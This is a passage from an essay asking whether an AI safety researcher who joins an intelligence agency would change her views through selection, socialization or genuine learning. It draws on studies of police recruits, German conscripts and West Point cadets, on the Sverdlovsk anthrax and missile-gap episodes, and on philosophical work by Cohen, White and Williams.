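Three quarters of the gap would exist even if nobody had changed. But a researcher who arrives in the fifth year and compares the staff with the public sees only the 3.0-point difference and cannot tell how much of it comes from selection and how much from change. Another might compare the 80 veterans with a new class of entrants who average 6.0, as the veterans' class once did. She finds a difference of 1.0 and may attribute all of it to working at the agency, although a quarter of it exists only because the least worried people left. To measure the 0.75 points that come from people changing, a researcher has to question all 100 entrants on their first day and later follow up with the 80 who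 stayed.

Even the 0.75 may have little to do with the agency. Suppose a foreign attack in the third year raised the public's average from 4.0 to 4.5. The recruits would probably have moved by about as much if they had never joined, leaving 0.25 to attribute to the agency. Garnett, Leuprecht and Caal-Lam (2025), in *Officers and Civilians*, cite research that found military and civilian views in the United States growing closer after the attacks of September 2001. Researchers therefore need to question similar outsiders at the same times as the recruits.

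Averages also don't show who moved. Perhaps all 80 moved up by 0.75, or 60 stayed where they were and 20 moved up by three points each. If Ruth is one of the 20, the small average shouldn't reassure her, because she moved four times as far.

### Who wants to join

Some differences appear years before people join the police. In *Late adolescents entering college intending a career as police officers*, Newman, Reny and colleagues (2025) used surveys of more than 13 million new college students and found that those who planned to join the police were already further to the right politically than other students. They note that many people believe policing attracts such recruits, but that there had been surprisingly little evidence for this. However, the surveys recorded only plans, and many of the students who plan this at eighteen are doing something else by twenty-five.

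Selection can also be mundane. In another study that Garnett and colleagues review, researchers compared military cadets with civilian students and traced the differences in their attitudes largely to sex and party. West Point, the US Army's academy, had more men. If an agency hired mostly men, its staff would differ from the public on any question that divides men from women, however little the agency influenced them.

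Childhood may also shape attitudes more than service does. Elin Bjarnegård and colleagues surveyed young men in Thailand about violence and patriarchal values. According to Sabeti's *When it comes to elevating violence what comes first*, they concluded that violence in childhood helped to form such values and that later military experience did not. This counts against the idea that armies create these attitudes, though the survey depends on the men's memories of their childhoods.

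Evidence of selection is not evidence against change after people join, because a person can arrive with right-leaning views and leave with views further to the right. *Distinctive Military Attitudes among U.S. Enlistees, 1976-1997* (Bachman and colleagues, 2000) examined both selection and socialization, and Garnett and colleagues report that both played a role.

### Police officers over ten years

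The best support for the selection view comes from *Becoming Bureaucrats* (2014), for which the American political scientist Zachary Oberfield followed new police officers and welfare caseworkers through their first two years. He found that the kind of officials they became depended a good deal on who they were when they arrived. The police officers' views about when to use force came from both what they brought with them and what they experienced at work.

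Oberfield's *Change and stability in public workforce development* (2019) extends the study of the police cohort to ten years and measures officers' attitudes, identities and motivations. Oberfield found little evidence that the department had radically remade them. Because police departments train their recruits unusually intensely, he took this as a sign that recruitment may shape public workforces in general more than anything that happens after entry.

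His other main result counts against part of Schneider's argument. If people who don't fit tend to leave, the officers who quit should have been those whose attitudes matched the department's least, but Oberfield found that fit was not a key reason why officers left. His findings therefore support the claim that people mostly stay as they were, but not the claim that organizations become uniform by losing their misfits. The word "radically" also leaves room for moderate change, and he studied only one city department.

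Bardi and colleagues (2014) found something similar for values, which are broad priorities such as security, achievement or the welfare of others. In *Value Stability and Change During Self-Chosen Life Transitions*, they followed new police recruits, students of psychology and business, and Poles who had moved to Britain. In each group, people's values already suited the new setting early in the transition. The recruits and students showed little sign of adjusting later. The migrants did adjust, and Bardi and colleagues thought this was because migration had changed more parts of their lives.

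Their explanation makes Ruth's case harder to predict. She stayed in her own country and does roughly the same tests as before, so she resembles the police recruits and the students. But her job limits whom she can talk to about her day, what she can publish and where she can travel without telling anyone, and it requires her to report certain friends. If adjustment depends on how much of a person's life changes at once, an intelligence job might have more effect than police training.

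### What police recruits learn in six months

John Van Maanen, who later devised the scheme of induction methods with Schein, found much faster change. *Police Socialization*, a 1972 working paper published in final form in 1975, reports his study of 136 recruits to the police department of a large American city he called Union City. The recruits were in four training classes at different stages, and he sent each class the same questionnaires five months in a row, so that together the classes covered the period from a recruit's first day to about the seventh month. He also questioned 42 patrolmen with two years' experience.

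To measure motivation, Van Maanen listed seven kinds of police work, such as investigation and community relations, and five rewards, such as approval from a supervisor or from fellow officers. Recruits rated how likely they were to gain each reward by working especially hard at each kind of work, and how much they wanted each reward. He multiplied the two ratings and combined the results into a score between −18 and +18. A separate 15-item questionnaire measured commitment to the department.

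Recruits began highly motivated, but their motivation scores soon fell. By the sixth month their attitudes had begun to resemble those of the experienced men. Their commitment also fell but stayed above the level other researchers had found among managers and among bank, hospital and utility employees.

Selection cannot explain a fall within the same group of people, and attrition explains little of it here. Only three of the 136 recruits failed to graduate with their classes. The response rate to the questionnaires dropped from 90 percent to 57 percent, but nearly all the recruits who stopped responding were still in the department, and their earlier answers had been similar to everyone else's. Van Maanen concluded that the police system produces major changes in virtually everyone who enters it.

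Each sergeant rated his recruits once, in December 1970, and Van Maanen compared the ratings with the recruits' motivation at each stage. Recruits who had been keen in their first month tended to have better ratings, but by the seventh month the better-rated recruits tended to be the less motivated ones. Sergeants also preferred recruits who felt more committed to the department. These patterns suggest that a newcomer who wanted to do well had to be loyal without being zealous. Van Maanen, who also spent time in the department as a participant, often heard the advice to "lie low, hang loose and don't expect too much".

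This is a serious problem for anyone who claims that organizations hardly affect their members. But the recruits wanted the rewards almost as much at the end as at the start. They had become less confident that hard work would earn them. A recruit still valued his sergeant's approval but had concluded, perhaps correctly, that extra effort did not win it. People who have waited six months for a job also tend to start it with high hopes, and without a comparison group of newcomers elsewhere, we can't tell how much of the fall was specific to the police.

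Van Maanen and Oberfield may therefore both be right. They studied different departments several decades apart, and a recruit can become disillusioned with an employer within six months and still see himself the same way ten years later. Ruth could learn just as quickly that nobody at the agency thanks her for raising loss of control. She might stop raising it within her first year and still rank it first when she retires. She would appear unchanged in Oberfield's kind of evidence, but the agency would have lost the benefit of her view.

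### German conscripts

German conscription gave psychologists an unusually good way to separate selection from change. Until Germany suspended it in 2011, young men had to serve, but conscientious objectors could do civilian work instead. Jackson, Thoemmes and colleagues (2012), in *Military training and personality trait development*, tested men in high school and again after their service. They focused mainly on agreeableness, a trait that includes warmth and consideration for others.

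The future soldiers were already less agreeable than the future civilian workers, by 0.29 standard deviations. If the scores followed a normal curve, a randomly chosen future civilian worker would have been more agreeable than a randomly chosen future soldier about 58 times in 100. The future soldiers also scored slightly lower on neuroticism and on openness to new experience.

*Be all you can be* (Fradera, 2012) describes how the researchers tested whether service itself had an effect. They matched 241 soldiers with 628 civilians who had similar personalities beforehand, and everybody served for nine months. Two years after training, both groups had become more agreeable, as young adults usually do, but the civilians had gained 0.32 standard deviations and the soldiers 0.21. The two groups had developed alike on every other trait.

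The recruits had therefore become warmer since school, but by about 0.11 standard deviations less than they would have without the army. Jackson and colleagues found that this difference persisted five years after training, when the men were at college or in civilian jobs. As a rough comparison, the gap at entry was more than twice as large. Jackson said in Washington University in St. Louis' *Military service changes personality, makes vets less agreeable* (2012) that the changes appeared small. He also attributed much of the maturity that armies claim to produce to young men growing up anyway.

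When other researchers repeated the comparison, they found only the gap at entry. *Compulsory Military Service and Personality Development* (Schult and Sparfeldt, 2015) used a long-running survey of German households to compare 129 men who had done military or civilian service between 2005 and 2009. The future soldiers were again less agreeable, by 0.33 standard deviations. But on a seven-point scale, the soldiers' agreeableness then rose from 5.08 to 5.17, while that of the men in civilian service fell from 5.38 to 5.20. The gap almost closed, whereas Jackson's results suggested it would widen, though neither group's change was large enough to rule out chance.

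This doesn't refute Jackson, because a real effect of 0.11 would usually go undetected with 55 soldiers and 74 civilians. Schult and Sparfeldt did, however, include men from every type of school and every German state, whereas Jackson's sample was bound for college and came from one state. Together, the two studies make it fairly certain that soldiers already differed from civilians at entry, while the effect of service looks small and doubtful.

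The results apply only loosely to Ruth. Nine months is short compared with a career, and less agreeable people don't necessarily see more threats. The German men also had to choose between two kinds of compulsory work, whereas Ruth volunteered. Jackson and colleagues cautioned, in a passage that Time quoted, that selection may work differently in countries without conscription. Selection is probably stronger among volunteers, because people with no interest in the army can stay away.

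### Cadets and civilian lives

American officer training provides better evidence that an institution can change what people think is right. In *Combatant socialization and norms of restraint*, the political scientist Andrew Bell studied how future army officers weigh civilian lives. He described a "combatant's trilemma", in which an officer can usually have only two of three things: military advantage, safety for his own soldiers and safety for civilians. Ratner's *How to Train Your Dragoon* illustrates this with an enemy post beside a family's house. An airstrike destroys the post at no risk to the soldiers but may kill the family. Soldiers on foot can spare the family at greater risk to themselves. If the officer does nothing, nobody dies but the enemy post remains.

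Bell surveyed cadets at West Point and in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps (ROTC), which trains officers at civilian universities. According to Ratner, first-year cadets in both programs held fairly similar views. They tended to think an officer could justify killing a civilian to save a soldier, but not to accomplish a mission. Final-year cadets in both programs were significantly less willing to accept civilian deaths to accomplish a mission. At West Point, most final-year cadets also rejected killing a civilian to save a soldier, and they were more willing to put their own unit at risk to protect civilians. Final-year ROTC cadets answered these last two questions much as first-years did.

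He also surveyed civilian students, whose views were about the same in the first and final years, so the cadets' greater restraint probably did not come from growing older or going to college. The difference was larger at West Point, where cadets spend four years largely cut off from civilian life. This is what one would expect if intense socialization has more effect.

Bell's study is weaker because it compared first-year and final-year cadets at the same time instead of following the same cadets through. Some cadets drop out, and those who remain might always have cared more about civilians. But dropouts alone are unlikely to explain the difference. As a made-up example, suppose 60 of 100 first-year cadets would kill a civilian to save a soldier. If 20 cadets left and all of them held that view, 40 of the remaining 80 would still hold it. Even this extreme case leaves an even split, whereas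 West Point's final-year cadets were broadly opposed to killing the civilian.

Some of the difference may be compliance, since after four years of lectures on the laws of war, cadets know which answers their instructors would like. Cadets' earlier political loyalties also partly survive long exposure to military training. Bell, Gift and Monten (2022), in *The moral foundations of restraint*, surveyed cadets close to receiving their commissions in 12 ROTC battalions and found that those who leaned toward the Democrats still gave civilian protection more weight than those who leaned toward the Republicans.

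Bell's results are evidence against the selection view, but they don't support the most pessimistic version of the opposing view. People who warn Ruth against her job assume that a security institution would make her more willing to accept harm to outsiders for the sake of an advantage. West Point seems to have made its cadets less willing to accept such harm, because the army had decided to teach restraint and spend time on it. If Ruth's agency taught its analysts about AI accidents for four years and promoted those who took the subject seriously, socialization might serve her purpose.

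### Comparisons at a single moment

Several other studies describe the people inside these institutions but don't show how they came to be that way. *What Makes a Military Professional?* (Brooks, Robinson and Urben, 2022) uses a survey of 1,468 West Point cadets, conducted in the winter of 2019 to 2020, about the professional norms of officers. It compares the cadets' views with a theory by the political scientist Samuel Huntington, who thought officers should stay out of party politics and leave the decision to go to war to civilians, who should then let the officers run the war.

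The cadets fell into five groups. Some accepted Huntington's norms, some rejected them, some gave inconsistent answers and some would not commit themselves. About a quarter had what Brooks and colleagues called motivated norms, which they followed when convenient and dropped when those norms clashed with their party loyalties. An earlier preprint from the same survey, *Huntington, Janowitz, or None of the Above?* (2020), described the cadets' commitment as selective and superficial.

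The preprint also used a list experiment, which can help to tell belief from compliance. Half the respondents see a list of, for example, four statements, and the other half see the same four plus a sensitive one. Everyone reports only how many statements they agree with, so nobody reveals an opinion on the sensitive one. If the first half agree with 2.1 on average and the second half with 2.4, about 30 percent must agree with the extra statement. The researchers concluded that a significant number of cadets put following orders above upholding democratic traditions.

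The quarter of cadets who still put party loyalty above the academy's rules give the selection view some support, since the academy had evidently not erased the loyalties they arrived with. But no one had questioned them before they arrived. They may have been more partisan at seventeen, and West Point may have moved them a good way toward Huntington's ideal. It may also have failed badly, if they were less partisan when they came.

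The same problem affects studies of older officers. Garnett and colleagues compared more than 1,000 graduates of Canada's military colleges with the general population. The graduates were more interested in politics, more inclined to hold individuals responsible for their own success and slightly further to the right, but no more satisfied with Canadian democracy. The researchers acknowledge that they can say little about socialization because they had no comparable sample of officers from civilian universities.

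*Is There a Public–Military Gap in the United States?* comes closest to measuring threat perception. It compares the views of 470 serving American officers with those of a representative sample of the public on the use of force, the likely direction of national security over the next decade, and the causes and costs of future wars. Huntington had described some of the differences it found, but not others. The study measures the equivalent of the 3.0 points in the invented example, and its results would look the same whether the officers had changed a great deal or had thought this way since childhood.

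### Officials in Brussels

Ruth is a civilian expert in her thirties, so evidence about officials may apply to her better than evidence about cadets. The political scientist Liesbet Hooghe studied senior staff of the European Commission, the executive body of the European Union, in *Several Roads Lead to International Norms, but Few Via International Socialization* (2005). She chose the Commission because its officials have long careers in a body that exists to promote European integration, so socialization should be easier to find there than in other international organizations.

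The officials supported European authority over national governments fairly strongly, but Hooghe found that this owed more to their earlier lives than to their time in Brussels. Their support varied with their party loyalties, whether they had worked in a national ministry, and how their home country divided power between levels of government. Someone from a federal country, for example, is already used to several governments sharing authority.

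Hooghe inferred the effect of the Commission from differences between officials with different backgrounds and careers, and did not measure anyone before entry. Such data make it hard to tell whether enthusiasts for Europe tend to stay longer or skeptics who stay tend to become less skeptical. The Commission is also far more open than an intelligence agency, since its officials can read hostile press coverage of their work and argue about it at home.

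### Applying this to intelligence staff

The studies differ a good deal in what they can show, and their sample sizes are a poor guide to it.

| Study | People | Design | Can it tell selection from change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jackson and colleagues | German conscripts | Same men before and after, with matched civilians | Yes |
| Schult and Sparfeldt | German conscripts | Same men before and after, with civilians | In principle, but the groups are small |
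| Oberfield | Police officers | Same people over ten years | Yes, for one department |
| Bardi and colleagues | Police recruits, students, migrants | Same people during a transition | Yes |
| Van Maanen | Police recruits | Same people over several months | Shows early change, but not how much is peculiar to the police |
| *Combatant socialization and norms of restraint* | American cadets | First-years against final-years, with civilian students | Partly |
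| Hooghe | Commission officials | Officials with different backgrounds and careers | Partly |
| Newman and colleagues | Students who plan police careers | Surveys before entry | Shows selection only |
| Brooks and colleagues | West Point cadets | One survey | No |
| Garnett and colleagues | Canadian military graduates | One survey | No |

The studies that can separate selection from change mostly favor selection. People arrive with much of what distinguishes them, and later changes in values and personality tend to be small. But these studies measured warmth, identity and broad priorities. Ruth's friends have a narrower worry, about which she thinks is worse, a Chinese lead or an accident. Opinions of that kind probably change more easily than personality does, as shifts in public opinion during wars suggest. Bell's cadets are the nearest parallel, and they seem to have changed.

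Intelligence staff might also change more than police officers do. Police officers hear from the public every day, often angrily, and can describe their work to friends outside the police, whereas analysts with security clearances discuss theirs mainly with people who have been through the same vetting. None of these researchers could investigate whether this makes analysts more susceptible to their colleagues' views, because none of them studied people who work in secret. National security rules make it difficult for academics to survey even ordinary serving soldiers, so Garnett and colleagues had to go through an alumni association.

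The greater difficulty is that Ruth is not a typical recruit. Most people who join the police or the army broadly approve of what the institution does, so they can fit in without changing. Oberfield's officers had little reason to change. Ruth joined partly to restrain the agency, and on Schneider's own model a person like her is a misfit who will probably leave. If she stays, she faces a pressure that the average recruit in these studies never felt. A cohort of a thousand mostly contented officers could show no change on average even if the three who joined to reform the department changed completely.

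It is hard to tell from the views of safety researchers in government whether their agency changed them. Suppose ten safety researchers work at an agency and eight of them talk mainly about China. The agency may have persuaded them, or a hundred may have considered applying and only those who already worried about China did. To find out, somebody would have to follow safety researchers from before they applied, then compare those who joined with those who turned down an offer to work at a university. The agency would also have to allow its staff to take part.

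## The view that changed minds have often learned something

When Ruth's old colleagues describe her change of mind as drift, they assume she was right at thirty-one. At that age, most of what she knew about foreign AI programs came from newspapers and published papers. If she ranked a rival state too low because she couldn't see what it was doing, ranking it higher now is a correction. People who take this view think such corrections are common and that friends outside the agency mistake them for disloyalty.

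Only some of what Ruth learns comes from secret files. Suppose her section chief asks her to draft the pause in training that she used to recommend. She has to explain how inspectors would know whether a foreign laboratory had stopped and what the government would do if it hadn't. After a month she still can't answer the question about inspectors, and she stops supporting a pause that would bind only American companies. She is also now responsible for results. A false alarm at the nonprofit caused her some embarrassment, but at the agency it may lead a team to spend a year investigating the wrong laboratory.

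Her new respect for secrecy may have an equally good cause. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a history written inside the CIA, quotes Allen Dulles, then the agency's director, telling senators in 1960 that information about failed Soviet missile tests was sensitive because of the sources behind it. A percentage that looks harmless to an outsider could help a Soviet security officer work out where to look for the leak. Ruth could easily have missed this at the nonprofit, where nobody's safety depended on hiding how she had found something out.

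### Anthrax at Sverdlovsk

An anthrax outbreak that began in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in April 1979 killed at least 68 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. The other possibility was that spores had escaped from a military laboratory, which would suggest that the Soviet Union was violating the 1972 treaty against biological weapons.

A CIA report of October 1979 treated a weapons accident as one possible explanation for the outbreak but found too little evidence for it, according to *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001). Analysts then went back to satellite images and intercepted signals from that spring and found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military site called Compound 19, and of a visit by the Soviet defense minister. By about 1980 the CIA considered the evidence for an accident circumstantial but compelling.

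The CIA also asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons, to examine its evidence. He doubted the agency's explanation. The agencies' sources were mostly secondhand reports from Soviet doctors, and an American professor who had been living in Sverdlovsk at the time had noticed nothing unusual. Meselson also had good reason to distrust the accusers, because he had helped investigate an American charge that Soviet allies were using a poison called "yellow rain", and that charge turned out to be unsubstantiated. In 1988 he called the tainted-meat story "completely plausible and consistent" with what scientists knew about anthrax.

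In a secret memo, *Soviet Explanations of 1979 Anthrax Outbreak*, the senior intelligence officer Einsel (1988) conceded that the Soviet story about bad meat was plausible but listed what it failed to explain. By the Soviets' own account, two thirds of the victims were male, nearly all were adults, and no household had more than one case. This would be strange if families had shared bad meat, but much less so if spores had drifted over people at work. Einsel also had intelligence that pointed to an airborne release. But Meselson's visitors were presenting the household figures in public, so a skeptical outsider could have made much of the same argument.

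In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the outbreak had come from an accident at a biological weapons facility. Meselson took a team to Sverdlovsk that year and again in 1993. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994) reported that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the military site, in line with the wind shortly before the outbreak, and concluded that the spores had come from the site. A defector who had helped run the Soviet program revealed that it was even larger than Washington had alleged.

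A biologist who joined the CIA in 1979 and came to believe in a secret Soviet weapons program would therefore have been right, even if she seemed captured to her friends at Harvard. She might also have picked up some errors. A Defense Intelligence Agency pamphlet attached to Einsel's memo described a probable explosion and relayed reports of hundreds of deaths, but people in the Soviet program later blamed maintenance staff for failing to replace a filter. Meselson and the American analysts never agreed on how much had escaped. He estimated a gram or less, while they estimated pounds.

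### How filtering changes what a report means

An agency mostly collects evidence on what its leaders have told it to look for. If they ask for signs that a rival's AI program is close to success, analysts will probably find some, because a large order of chips or a boastful speech can look like evidence of a breakthrough. Ruth is unlikely to get a memo about a week in which the rival did nothing of interest, so the reports she reads may all be accurate and still give her a false impression.

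An invented example shows how much this matters. Ruth thinks there is a 20% chance that a rival's program is close to success. She then reads an alarming report. She would see such a report 90% of the time if the program were close to success, and 60% of the time if it were not. The table applies these figures to 100 imaginary cases, and the program is close to success in 20 of them. The last two rows show what happens if she overlooks the filtering and assumes she would see such a report only 10% of the time when the program is not close to success.

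| | She sees an alarming report | She sees none |
|---|---|---|
| Claim true (20 cases) | 18 | 2 |
| Claim false (80 cases) | 48 | 32 |
| What she should then believe | 18 of 66, or 27% | 2 of 34, or 6% |
| Claim false, if she overlooks the filtering (80 cases) | 8 | 72 |
| What she would then believe | 18 of 26, or 69% | 2 of 74, or 3% |

So the report should raise her estimate that the rival is close to success from 20% to about 27%. If she overlooks the filtering, she raises it to about 69% and mistakenly concludes that the rival is probably close.

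Ordinary office habits can produce a 60% chance of a false alarm. Suppose nine reports on the rival arrive in a month, each with a 10% chance of looking alarming by accident, and a colleague forwards any that do to Ruth. If the reports are independent, the chance that she receives at least one is 1 − 0.9⁹, or about 61%. She mistakenly treats the forwarded report as if it were the only one written.

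The report is still evidence even though it was filtered, so Ruth should end up a little more worried than a friend who never saw it. Her friends' evidence is filtered too. Her old nonprofit looked for dangerous behavior in AI models, and a tester who tries a thousand prompts and publishes the worst answer has filtered the evidence much as the helpful colleague did. Ruth may have arrived with an exaggerated fear of one danger and then come to exaggerate a second.

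### The missile gap

In the late 1950s many American officials believed in a "missile gap", a growing Soviet lead in missiles that could reach the United States. The Soviet Union had tested such a missile in August 1957 and launched the first satellites soon afterward. In February 1959 its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that mass production was under way, and that June a CIA paper accepted this as fact. But a leader with hardly any missiles also has reason to claim he has many, so analysts could have expected the boast either way.

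Parkinson and Potter compare the official projections of February 1960 with the number of launchers that later analysis found.

| Date | Actual launchers | Projection by the agencies jointly | Air Force projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

There had been warning signs. That spring a working group reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only the known test range. Analysts explained this away by saying that spy planes had not yet covered large parts of the country. They found it harder to explain why there was no trace of the builders. Roland Inlow, the deputy head of a CIA task force on Soviet missiles, thought a program of the predicted size would need up to 500,000 construction workers.

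Nevertheless, in August 1960 the director of the CIA still expected 400 launchers by mid-1963, while the Air Force expected 700 and the Army and Navy 200. *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, the estimate containing these forecasts, was later published by the State Department's Office of the Historian. It acknowledged that nobody had identified an operational launch site outside the test range, and it relied partly on assumptions about what Soviet planners would want. The Army's intelligence chief objected that much of the direct evidence was negative and that dismissing it led to overestimates. In terms of Ruth's example, he was asking his colleagues to use the column for cases in which no alarming report arrives.

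The agencies' disagreements also matched their interests. Parkinson and Potter report that the estimate's 36 dissenting footnotes supported the short-term interests of the individual services. The two historians wrote for the CIA, which had quarreled with the Air Force over these numbers, so they were not neutral. But the Air Force, which operated American bombers and long-range missiles, did make the least accurate forecasts.

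Further secret evidence corrected the mistake. American satellites began photographing the Soviet Union in August 1960, and in May 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, reported that Khrushchev's missile program was mostly bluff. After reading his reports, Inlow admitted that the earlier evidence "really hadn't been much." That September the agencies cut their estimate to 10 to 25 launchers, according to the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). They also predicted 75 to 125 for mid-1963, and the true figure was 91.

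A recruit who became more afraid of Soviet missiles in 1959 was adopting a mistaken belief, while one who became less afraid in the autumn of 1961 was learning something. Both could have truthfully said that classified files had changed their minds.

### Beliefs that depend on where a person worked

Ruth would probably still rank loss of control first if she had taken a university job instead. Her friends may think this discredits her new view, though philosophers have argued about whether it does.

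In *Paradoxes of Conviction*, one of his Gifford Lectures, the philosopher G. A. Cohen said he chose Oxford over Harvard in 1961 mainly because leaving Montreal for Europe seemed more exciting. At Oxford he learned to separate statements that are true by the meaning of their words, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", from those whose truth depends on more than that. Harvard's leading philosopher, W. V. Quine, rejected this distinction, and so did most people of Cohen's generation who studied there. Cohen had worked hard at Quine's arguments and decided they were bad. It still disturbed him that he would probably have decided otherwise at Harvard, since having studied at Oxford is no reason to think the distinction sound.

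Cohen turned this into a general argument. A person has no good reason to prefer her belief to a rival one unless she can justifiably think her grounds are better than her opponent's. Many people can see that they disagree with their opponents because of upbringing or training, not because they have better grounds. Their beliefs therefore seem irrational, although few of us would call them that. Cohen was unsure whether the argument was sound. He thought it didn't apply to someone who believes the earth is round because he was raised to, since that person can also point to overwhelming evidence.

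Roger White, a philosopher at MIT, examined such challenges in *You just believe that because* (2010) and argued that learning where a belief came from need not undermine it. For example, he believes a friend's new baby is a boy because he remembers that its name is Owen, and this memory is both the cause of his belief and a good reason for it. *Meta-Coherence vs. Humble Convictions* (2008), a philosophy blog post replying to Cohen's example, is more specific about the danger: the Oxford philosopher should give up his belief if he thinks the Harvard reasons are, impartially considered, just as weighty.

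Suppose Ruth has a twin, Naomi, who took the university job. If Ruth read intercepted messages that would have changed Naomi's mind too, the agency caused her belief the way White's memory caused his. If Ruth instead heard the same opinion at lunch for five years, she is in Cohen's position, because Naomi heard the opposite opinion at hers. Most real cases are a mixture, and the filtering example can help in thinking about them. Its 60% is the chance that the agency would have alarmed Ruth even if there were nothing to be alarmed about. The closer that figure gets to 90%, the weaker her alarm is as evidence about the rival.

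Ruth might answer that she knows the case for worrying about a rival in more depth than Naomi does. Cohen considered this kind of reply and rejected it, because the Oxford student who sees a deeper case for the distinction can be fairly sure that the Harvard student sees an equally deep case against it. Likewise, Naomi has spent the same five years studying how models fail. The sisters also have a harder time judging each other's case than Cohen and his opponents did, since those philosophers could read one another's articles. Naomi can't read Ruth's files, and Ruth may no longer give much weight to Naomi's work. Daniel Ellsberg, a former Pentagon official, warned that people with clearances learn to ignore people without them.

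Each may be tempted to dismiss the other's view, Naomi by saying that the agency has captured Ruth and Ruth by saying that Naomi has led a sheltered life, but neither remark is about the rival's program. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, calls it debunking when we reject what somebody reports by attributing a bias to them.

### When the job changes what a person values

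So far Ruth's beliefs have changed but her aim has not. The philosopher L. A. Paul writes about experiences that change what people care about, and her standard example is becoming a parent. *Transformative Experience*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, explains that it is hard to choose such an experience rationally because people can't know beforehand what it will be like, and because it will alter the values by which they judge it. Paul concludes that nobody can make these choices rationally in the usual way, by comparing how much they would value each outcome.

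Sebo and Paul (2019), in *Effective altruism and transformative experience*, apply the problem to people who want to do good. They ask whether a person who can foresee that a decision will change her preferences should decide only by her current preferences or also count her future ones.

This is a problem for the definition of value drift, which depends partly on whether the person would have rejected the change beforehand. Suppose Ruth spends a year responsible for a foreign engineer who passes her information and would go to prison if anyone identified him. Afterward she cares about keeping confidences in a way that no argument could have produced when she was at the nonprofit. She might have rejected this change in advance, and it isn't exactly a response to better evidence. It could therefore count as drift, even though many people would say she had grown up.

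Her approval doesn't settle the matter either. Parents are usually glad they became parents, and a recruit whom an agency had thoroughly indoctrinated would be glad of that too. In introducing an interview with Paul on his site, Preposterous Universe, the physicist Sean Carroll made the general point that people who have already made such a choice can't tell us whether it is good by the standards we hold now.

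It is unclear how often a government job has an effect like this. The studies of police officers found that the officers' values and identities changed little, which suggests that most recruits who change their minds change their beliefs rather than their values. Being responsible for a secret source may be more like parenthood than police training is, but nobody seems to have measured how it affects people.

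### Signs of learning

Ruth's friends can't read her files, but they can look at how her views changed, including whether the change followed particular evidence. The CIA's analysts changed their view of Sverdlovsk after they re-examined images and signals from that spring, and the missile estimate fell after new satellite coverage and Penkovsky's reports. In both cases someone could have named the month and the kind of source. If Ruth's only explanation is that everybody at work sees it that way, she fails this test. The test is a little unfair to people who learn slowly, because a hundred small reports can justify a change that no single one explains. And an alarming document may have reached her through a selective filter, so being able to name one is a good sign but doesn't prove much.

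It also helps to ask whether she changes her mind against the agency's interest as often as in its favor. In the filtering example, Ruth starts at 20%. If she allows for the filter, she has a 66% chance of moving up to 27% and a 34% chance of moving down to 6%, which still averages 20%. Someone who weighs evidence properly can't expect in advance to end up more worried on average. If Ruth overlooks the filter, she has the same chances of moving to 69% or 3%, which averages about 47%. An observer who understood the filter could therefore predict, before she had read anything, that working there would more than double her estimate on average.

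Her friends would need to look at many questions to use this test, because a rival may really be advancing, and an honest analyst would then report bad news several times in a row. They should also consider how far she moves each time. In the example, she moves up about twice as often as down, but the downward moves are about twice as large. If in five years every revision has made her agency's work look more urgent, and none has made a program look unnecessary, they have reason to worry.

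Finally, they can ask whether cleared people elsewhere reach the same view, especially people whose budgets don't depend on the answer. In August 1959, the CIA consulted a panel drawn largely from companies and the armed services. It had expected the Soviets to have carried out 30 to 40 missile tests, but they had carried out 25, so the panel concluded that the program was not a crash effort. It still thought the program might produce 400 to 500 missiles, because its evidence had the same gaps as everyone else's. Agreement among people who rely on the same incomplete evidence is weaker confirmation than it appears. Disagreement can also mislead. Meselson saw the intelligence on Sverdlovsk and had no stake in the agencies' success, but he was wrong for more than a decade.

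The comparison is most useful when one office disagrees with others that have seen the same material. In September 1961, when the other agencies had agreed on an estimate of 10 to 25 Soviet launchers, Air Force intelligence still estimated about 50. An Air Force analyst who checked her figure only with colleagues in her own office would have found nothing wrong with it.

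## The view that insiders can keep their purpose and change the agency

Some of Ruth's friends accept that agencies change people and still think she should take the job. If she turns it down, the agency will hire somebody else, who may care less about accidents. Once inside, she will hear about plans while officials can still alter them. Newcomers also sometimes bring standards that the institution adopts. After American soldiers massacred villagers at My Lai in Vietnam, the Pentagon ordered the armed services to make sure their plans complied with the law of war. By the Gulf War of 1991, military lawyers were working alongside the officers who chose targets. Most recruits, however, don't have an order from the top behind them, as those lawyers did.

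### George and the more zealous chemist

In *Utilitarianism* (1973), written with J. J. C. Smart, the philosopher Bernard Williams described a job offer much like Ruth's. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that studies chemical and biological warfare. George says he opposes such weapons. The older man isn't keen on them either, but he points out that the laboratory will carry on without George. He also knows that if George refuses, the job will go to a man with no scruples who would push the research along faster.

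Utilitarians judge an act by its effects on everyone's happiness, and Williams thought they would find it obvious that George should accept the job. On their view, a person who chooses not to prevent a bad outcome is responsible for it, even if somebody else causes it. Williams called this negative responsibility. He objected that it makes what George does with his life depend on other people's plans. George has built part of his life around opposing these weapons, yet on this view he must help make them because a stranger is eager to do so. Williams considered this an attack on George's integrity in the literal sense, because it separates his actions from his convictions.

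Someone might call George squeamish for putting his clean hands above other people's lives. Williams thought this reply only invited George to treat his moral feelings as unpleasant sensations, which he would do only if he were already a utilitarian. But Williams didn't think integrity should always come first. In his other example, a traveler can save nineteen hostages by shooting a twentieth, and Williams supposed the utilitarian was probably right in that case. He admitted that the hostages have no interest in the traveler's integrity. The people a new nerve gas might kill have no interest in George's either, and the main difference is that nobody knows who they are.

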